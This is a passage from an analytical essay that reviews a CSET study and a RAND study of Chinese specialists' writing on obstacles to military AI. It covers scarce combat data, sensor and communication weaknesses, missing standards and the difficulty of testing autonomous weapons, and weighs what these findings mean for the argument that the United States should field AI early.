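Supporters of early fielding often point to China. Chinese specialists have described many of the same faults in their own armed forces, and some worse ones. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), analyzed 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Most of the specialists thought the United States was ahead.

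Data was a central worry. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and the authors doubted that exercises, which lack the scale and intensity of combat, could replace war as a source of data. Researchers at a naval academy wrote that the military keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it. Others noted that even combat data would be hard to label reliably, because combat is confusing and the enemy tries to deceive.

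The vice chairman of a sensor industry group rated Chinese sensors well below the best foreign ones. Other authors worried that decoys and camouflage could fool the sensors. Radio links lacked the capacity for drone video, and jamming could cut them. The authors also complained that developers were building uncrewed boats and submarines without robust common standards, which makes the systems harder to connect.

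They concluded, as the arithmetic above shows, that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every possible situation. They called tests expensive and sometimes dangerous, and said China lacked standards for them. Several wanted each drone, sensor and network tested alone and then as part of the whole system, which might have exposed the faults in the American drone boats.

These are opinions, and some of the authors had no access to secret work. Bresnick also counted recommendations as signs of weakness, reasoning that open criticism of the military can damage a career in China. This is a sensible way to read cautious authors, but some of the recommendations may have been ordinary suggestions rather than admissions of weakness.

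*The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a more recent review for the research organization RAND, found some of the same problems in more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. The articles still described real-world data as scarce and poorly integrated, especially for underwater operations and air combat. They proposed collecting more data, generating artificial data and designing algorithms that need fewer examples. They also called for officers to learn more about AI, including how to question its answers.

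Wang and colleagues found reports of several Chinese units using AI in logistics. They found only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up targeting decisions or coordinate groups of machines, with no evidence of actual use. Secrecy could partly explain the lack of evidence. China displayed uncrewed combat systems at a military parade in September 2025, but a parade is even weaker evidence of reliability than a demonstration.

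Both reviews weaken the claim that the United States must cut back on testing to keep up with China, at least as things stood in mid-2025. Wang and colleagues also give some support to early fielding, because they consider exercises and combat the best sources of the data that China lacks. Russia, unlike China, already gets such data every day in Ukraine.
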